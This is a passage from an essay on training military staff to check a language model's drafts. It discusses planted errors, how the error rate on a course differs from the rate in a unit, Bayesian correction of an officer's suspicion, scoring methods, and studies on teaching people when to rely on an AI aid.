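The announcement in the second step has weaker support. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* found that correct information did not fully undo what trainees had learned. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes the research as inconclusive and cites two studies in which showing people the likelihood of a target did not significantly change the prevalence effect, because they relied more on what they had experienced. Trainers should still make an honest announcement, since it takes a minute and ends a deception, but they shouldn't count on it to replace the third step. The long block at 2% and the combination of all three steps are proposals.

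### Errors where the model really fails

The AutoCAMS experiments suggest that ten wrong unit designations might teach the captain to check designations and little else. Each function of the aid should therefore contain at least one planted error, and at least one of these errors should delete something. The rest should go where the real model fails most, so that she learns when checking is worth her time.

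Suppose a division has kept 1,000 of the model's drafts, 20 of them wrong. A hundred of the drafts contain time-distance calculations, including 8 of the wrong ones. The captain needs about 17 hours to check those hundred, or roughly two hours per error if she catches them all. The other 900 drafts contain 12 errors and take 150 hours to check, or twelve and a half hours per error. If she has time to check only some of the drafts, she should know that she is likely to find errors faster in the ones with time-distance calculations.

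Researchers have tried to teach people such patterns before they use an AI system. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) proposed practice on specially chosen cases, on the theory that people apply what they learn from one case to others like it. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), Mozannar, Lee and colleagues automated the search for patterns with an algorithm that looked for groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI when they shouldn't, or ignored it when it was right. A language model then described each group, and participants studied the descriptions with examples.

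In one experiment, participants looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from cars, with help from an image-recognition model. The model was right about 90% of the time when a picture contained more than five traffic lights but only 62% of the time when it contained one to four. Participants who had learned such patterns were right in 82.6% of cases, compared with 77.2% for those who had not. They also used the model's answer more often (25.5% of cases versus 16.5%), so learning where an aid fails doesn't have to make people avoid it.

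The same method had no effect when people answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early language model. Accuracy was 74.4% with the lesson and 75.0% without. Mozannar and colleagues point out that the model was far better at the questions than the participants, and that its explanations often included statements of uncertainty.

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) looks for other reasons and proposes two measures for deciding whether a pattern is worth teaching. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong cases that fit the pattern divided by the number of correct cases that fit it. For the time-distance drafts above, coverage is 8/20, or 40%, and the error ratio is 8/92, or about 0.09. A vaguer pattern such as "long orders" might cover 15 of the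 20 errors but also fit 585 correct drafts. Its error ratio would be about 0.03, and it would give people very little guidance.

Stringham and colleagues used a minimum ratio of 0.5, meaning the model is wrong at least once in three attempts. A good staff aid would have no error pattern that frequent, and they note that the rare failures of accurate models require a lower threshold. They also found that the patterns differ between models. On a set of school mathematics problems, five patterns passed the threshold for GPT-3.5 and only one for the newer GPT-4o. A list of typical errors therefore needs to be revised whenever the model changes.

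Poor descriptions may have caused part of the earlier failure. Stringham and colleagues gave GPT-4o a list of a model's mistakes and asked what they had in common. In most of their tests, it recovered the known patterns better than Mozannar's algorithm did. Trainers could do the same with the errors their staff has caught, as long as a person checks the answer against the drafts.

The choice of score also mattered. Mozannar and colleagues had measured how often the person and the model together got the answer right. Stringham and colleagues instead asked 20 people to predict, before and after the lesson, whether GPT-3.5 could be trusted with each question. Eighteen improved, but the study had no control group and everyone saw the same questions twice, so practice may explain some of the gain.

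The predictions got worse in four subjects. For questions about moral scenarios, accuracy fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because people applied the descriptions to questions they didn't fit. A captain who has learned that the model is bad at "timings" might also distrust every date in an annex. Trainers should include correct drafts that resemble the faulty ones, so that she learns when the pattern doesn't apply. They should also score finding errors and fixing them separately, since she may know that a crossing time needs checking but be unable to work out the right one.

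Anthis and colleagues found some evidence that the placement of errors may not matter much. Errors on easy diagrams, which people would find more surprising, did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones. But their main comparison used average bids, so it measured only how placement affected overall use of the tool. A course should also teach the captain which drafts to check first.

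### Correcting a suspicion

The captain reads a draft in her unit and feels about as suspicious of it as she did of some drafts on the course. Half of those drafts turned out to be wrong. How suspicious should she be of this one?

The answer depends on odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. The correction is

operational odds of error = training odds of error × (operational prior odds ÷ training prior odds).

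The prior odds that a draft is wrong, before she reads it, were 20 to 80 (0.25) on the course and are 2 to 98 (about 0.0204) in her unit. A 50% suspicion means odds of 1. Multiplying them by 0.0204 ÷ 0.25 gives odds of about 0.082, or a probability of 7.5%.

Suppose some oddity of wording appears in 10% of wrong drafts and 2.5% of correct ones. Of 2,000 drafts from the course, 400 are wrong, so the oddity appears in 40 wrong drafts and 40 correct ones, and half the drafts that contain it are wrong. Of 2,000 drafts from her unit, only 40 are wrong, so the oddity appears in 4 wrong drafts and 49 correct ones, and only 4 in 53 of the drafts that contain it are wrong.

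| Chance of error on the course (20% wrong) | Chance of error in the unit (2% wrong), given the same evidence |
|---|---|
| **50%** | 7.5% |
| **80%** | 25% |
| **90%** | 42% |
| **95%** | 61% |
| **99%** | 89% |

Strong evidence of an error holds up much better after the correction than weak evidence does. If she has found a phase line that contradicts the division's order, she can send the draft back whatever the rate. A draft that merely reads oddly is worth checking against the source again. Her decision also depends on how serious a missed error would be, so even a 7.5% chance of error can justify a rejection if the consequences are serious enough.

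The formula assumes that wrong drafts look the same on the course as in the unit, and that correct drafts do too. If the trainers planted clumsy errors, the captain's suspicion will be miscalibrated for the model's own errors. The formula also assumes that her suspicion fully reflects the course's error rate. The medical students who practised on mostly abnormal X-rays shifted their criterion only a little more than half as far as an ideal observer would have. If the course moved the captain only halfway in log odds, she should correct a 50% suspicion to about 22%, and the full correction would make her too trusting. Once she has adjusted to her unit through experience, she shouldn't apply the correction.

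### Can people apply it when told?

Most people can't do this calculation unaided, and presenting it as counts helps only partly. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite an analysis of many experiments in which only 4% of people solved such problems when given probabilities, and 24% did when given natural frequencies, which are counts such as "4 of 53 drafts". Weber and colleagues found that many of those who failed had turned the counts back into probabilities. In *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, managers did somewhat better, getting 19.7% of answers right with percentages and 38.8% with counts.

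Instruction helps more than format alone. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, taught 43 trainees at a Canadian military intelligence school to draw a tree that divides a group of cases into counts. Before and after the lesson, the trainees estimated the chance that a person belonged to one group and the chance that he belonged to the other, which should add up to 100%. The share whose estimates always did so rose from 54% to 83%, excluding three trainees who had often answered "fifty-fifty".

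Mandel tested the trainees straight after the lesson and had no untaught group for comparison. The two groups in every problem were equally common, so nobody had to adjust to a changed rate, as the captain must. He cites experiments by Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer on whether such lessons last. People who had practised with counts for an hour or two did as well five weeks later (three months in one experiment) as they had on the first day, while those who had learned the formula got markedly worse.

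All of these people worked on written problems with the numbers in front of them. The captain has only a vague feeling about a draft, and she has to notice that the feeling came from a course with a different rate. Expecting her to do the sum in her head at two in the morning seems unwise. A better plan is to teach the counts once, with the tree, and give her a card with a few lines from the table above. It is unknown whether officers would use such a card, so trainers should find out before they rely on it.

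### Correcting a score

A trainee's score needs a correction too. Suppose one officer catches 62% of wrong drafts and needlessly rejects 4.5% of correct ones, while another signs everything unread. If p is again the error rate, and H and F the shares of wrong and correct drafts an officer rejects, her accuracy is

pH + (1 − p)(1 − F).

On the course, where p is 20%, the first officer is right in 89% of cases and the second in 80%. At 2%, the first is right in 95% of cases and the second in 98%. Their order reverses although neither has changed her behaviour. When nearly all drafts are correct, accuracy mostly measures how many correct drafts an officer accepts, and an officer who accepts everything gets the highest possible score on that measure.

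Raw accuracy counts a missed error and a needless rejection as equally bad. To get a useful score, trainers need to specify how much worse one is than the other, then calculate the harm using the rate at which the AI makes errors in real use.

| | Accuracy at 20% | Accuracy at 2% | Harm in 1,000 drafts at 2%, both mistakes equally bad | Harm in 1,000 drafts at 2%, a missed error ten times as bad |
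|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Checks drafts** | 89% | 95% | 52 | 120 |
| **Signs everything** | 80% | 98% | 20 | 200 |

The first officer does less harm than the second once a missed error is more than about 3.6 times as bad as a needless rejection. This comparison leaves out the time she spends checking. If each check takes ten minutes and each needless rejection wastes five, her checking is worthwhile only when a missed error would waste nearly 14 hours of work. An order that sends a company to the wrong crossing would easily waste that much, but an error in a supply summary may not.

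The corrected score is also much less certain than it looks. A course with 40 correct drafts gives a poor estimate of how many correct drafts an officer would reject out of 980. If her true rate is 4.5%, the standard error from 40 drafts is 3.3 percentage points, so the corrected figure of 44 needless rejections could easily be 12 or 76. With 200 correct drafts, the standard error would fall to about 14 rejections. Trainers tend to concentrate on the planted errors, but they also need many more correct drafts to predict performance in routine use.

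The correction also assumes that H and F are fixed, which they probably aren't. The radiographers in Hardy and colleagues' study found fewer abnormalities in image banks that contained them at a realistic rate. Trainers should therefore calculate H and F from the final block where they can. That block has only two errors per officer, so H will be meaningful only for the whole class.

### When nobody knows the operational rate

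If staff find 2 wrong drafts in 100, the true error rate could be well below 1% or as high as 7%. Trainers can still plan by considering rates across that range.

| Operational error rate | A 50% suspicion from the course becomes | Share of the checking officer's objections that are right | Checking does less harm than signing everything if a missed error is worse by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
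| **0.5%** | 2% | 6% | 14 |
| **2%** | 7.5% | 22% | 3.6 |
| **7%** | 23% | 51% | 1.0 |

If a missed error is 20 times as bad as a needless rejection, then at every rate in the table this officer's habits are better than signing everything, again leaving out reading time. The trainers therefore don't need to know the rate to choose between the two. If a missed error is only five times as bad, the choice depends on the rate, so measuring the rate better becomes worth the trouble.

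The final block can also cover the range, perhaps with a long stretch at 1% with familiar orders and a shorter one at 7% with incomplete or contradictory reports, if the model does worse on those. The captain would then learn that the error rate depends on conditions she can recognise. She would also practise with an uneven rate, which kept people more alert in the engine-monitoring experiment.

*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) reviews the same problem in autonomous systems, such as robots that take plans from a language model. It recommends that a system change how much it relies on the model as evidence about the model's performance accumulates, and adds that some errors matter even when they are rare. A staff could therefore update its estimate of the rate every month and relax some checks as the record improves, but always compare restrictions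 on fires with the division's order.

### Adapting the rate to the trainee

Trainees start with different weaknesses, so they may need different practice. An officer who can't recognise an inverted phase line needs more examples of that error. One who can recognise it but didn't open the map needs to experience a failure after a run of good drafts. Both need more planted errors. An officer who sends back everything odd instead needs more correct drafts that look odd, with feedback that shows her they were fine.

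An automatic rule could raise the rate when a trainee checks too little and lower it when she checks too much, but caught errors are too few to show this reliably. An officer who catches 80% of errors in the long run has about a 26% chance of catching three or fewer of the first five, and a rule that reacted to this would give her extra errors because of bad luck. A log of the source paragraphs she opened, with a question or two about them, gives evidence from every draft, including the correct ones.

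The closest evidence is about adapting the aid's behaviour to the user's trust. In *Adjust for Trust*, users rated their trust in a simulated AI assistant after each decision. Doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Having the assistant give reasons for its advice when trust was low, and reasons against it when trust was high, reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. Attempts to infer trust from the record of each interaction, without asking users, did not work well enough.

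This suggests that adjusting to the individual can help, but the experiments changed the explanations, not the error rates. In the AutoCAMS experiments, people's trust also diverged from their checking, so trainers should base adjustments on measured checking and use trust ratings as a supplement.

When the error rate adapts to each officer, the one who checks least will see the most errors and may leave with the most distorted idea of the model. If she notices that errors follow whenever she relaxes, she may conclude that the instructor is punishing her, and learn nothing about the model. Trainers should therefore give everyone the same final block and grade everyone on the same drafts.

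### Realistic rates or inflated ones

Supporters of realistic training can argue that if the captain is going to meet one wrong draft in 50, a course should prepare her for that rate, because people carry habits from training into their work. In Wolfe's experiment, the influence of one block lasted through the next, even when the next had a lower rate and full feedback. Anthis and colleagues found that people who had seen more errors were less willing to pay for the tool, so staff trained at an inflated rate may lose some of the benefit of a good aid.

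In a fully realistic course, she would probably see one wrong draft or none, and if the course also copied her unit's feedback, nobody would tell her whether she had seen one. Realism is valuable at the end of training, when she already knows what an error looks like.

Supporters of inflating the error rate can reply that extra suspicion makes up for the lack of stakes in a classroom. People also start out trusting language models a great deal. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants followed a language model's advice 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65%. Some distrust may bring such trainees closer to the right level of trust.

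However, a high rate makes the captain stricter about everything, including supply tables. Trainers could instead teach and score the stakes of each kind of error separately. The experiments with cadets and aircrew suggest that some officers may not be too trusting to begin with, so trainers should measure how their own officers rely on the model before deciding that those officers need to be more suspicious.

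Neither side has a good solution to the shortage of time, which is the real reason for high rates. Practising on extracts could help. If a single paragraph and its source take one minute to compare, the captain can check 500 extracts in about eight hours, the time 50 full drafts would take. If ten of the extracts were wrong, she would see plenty of errors at a realistic rate of 2%, but she would get no practice in comparing one paragraph with another. A course could use extracts to practise catching wrong designations, wrong phase lines and omissions, and keep the inflated rate for a smaller number of full drafts.
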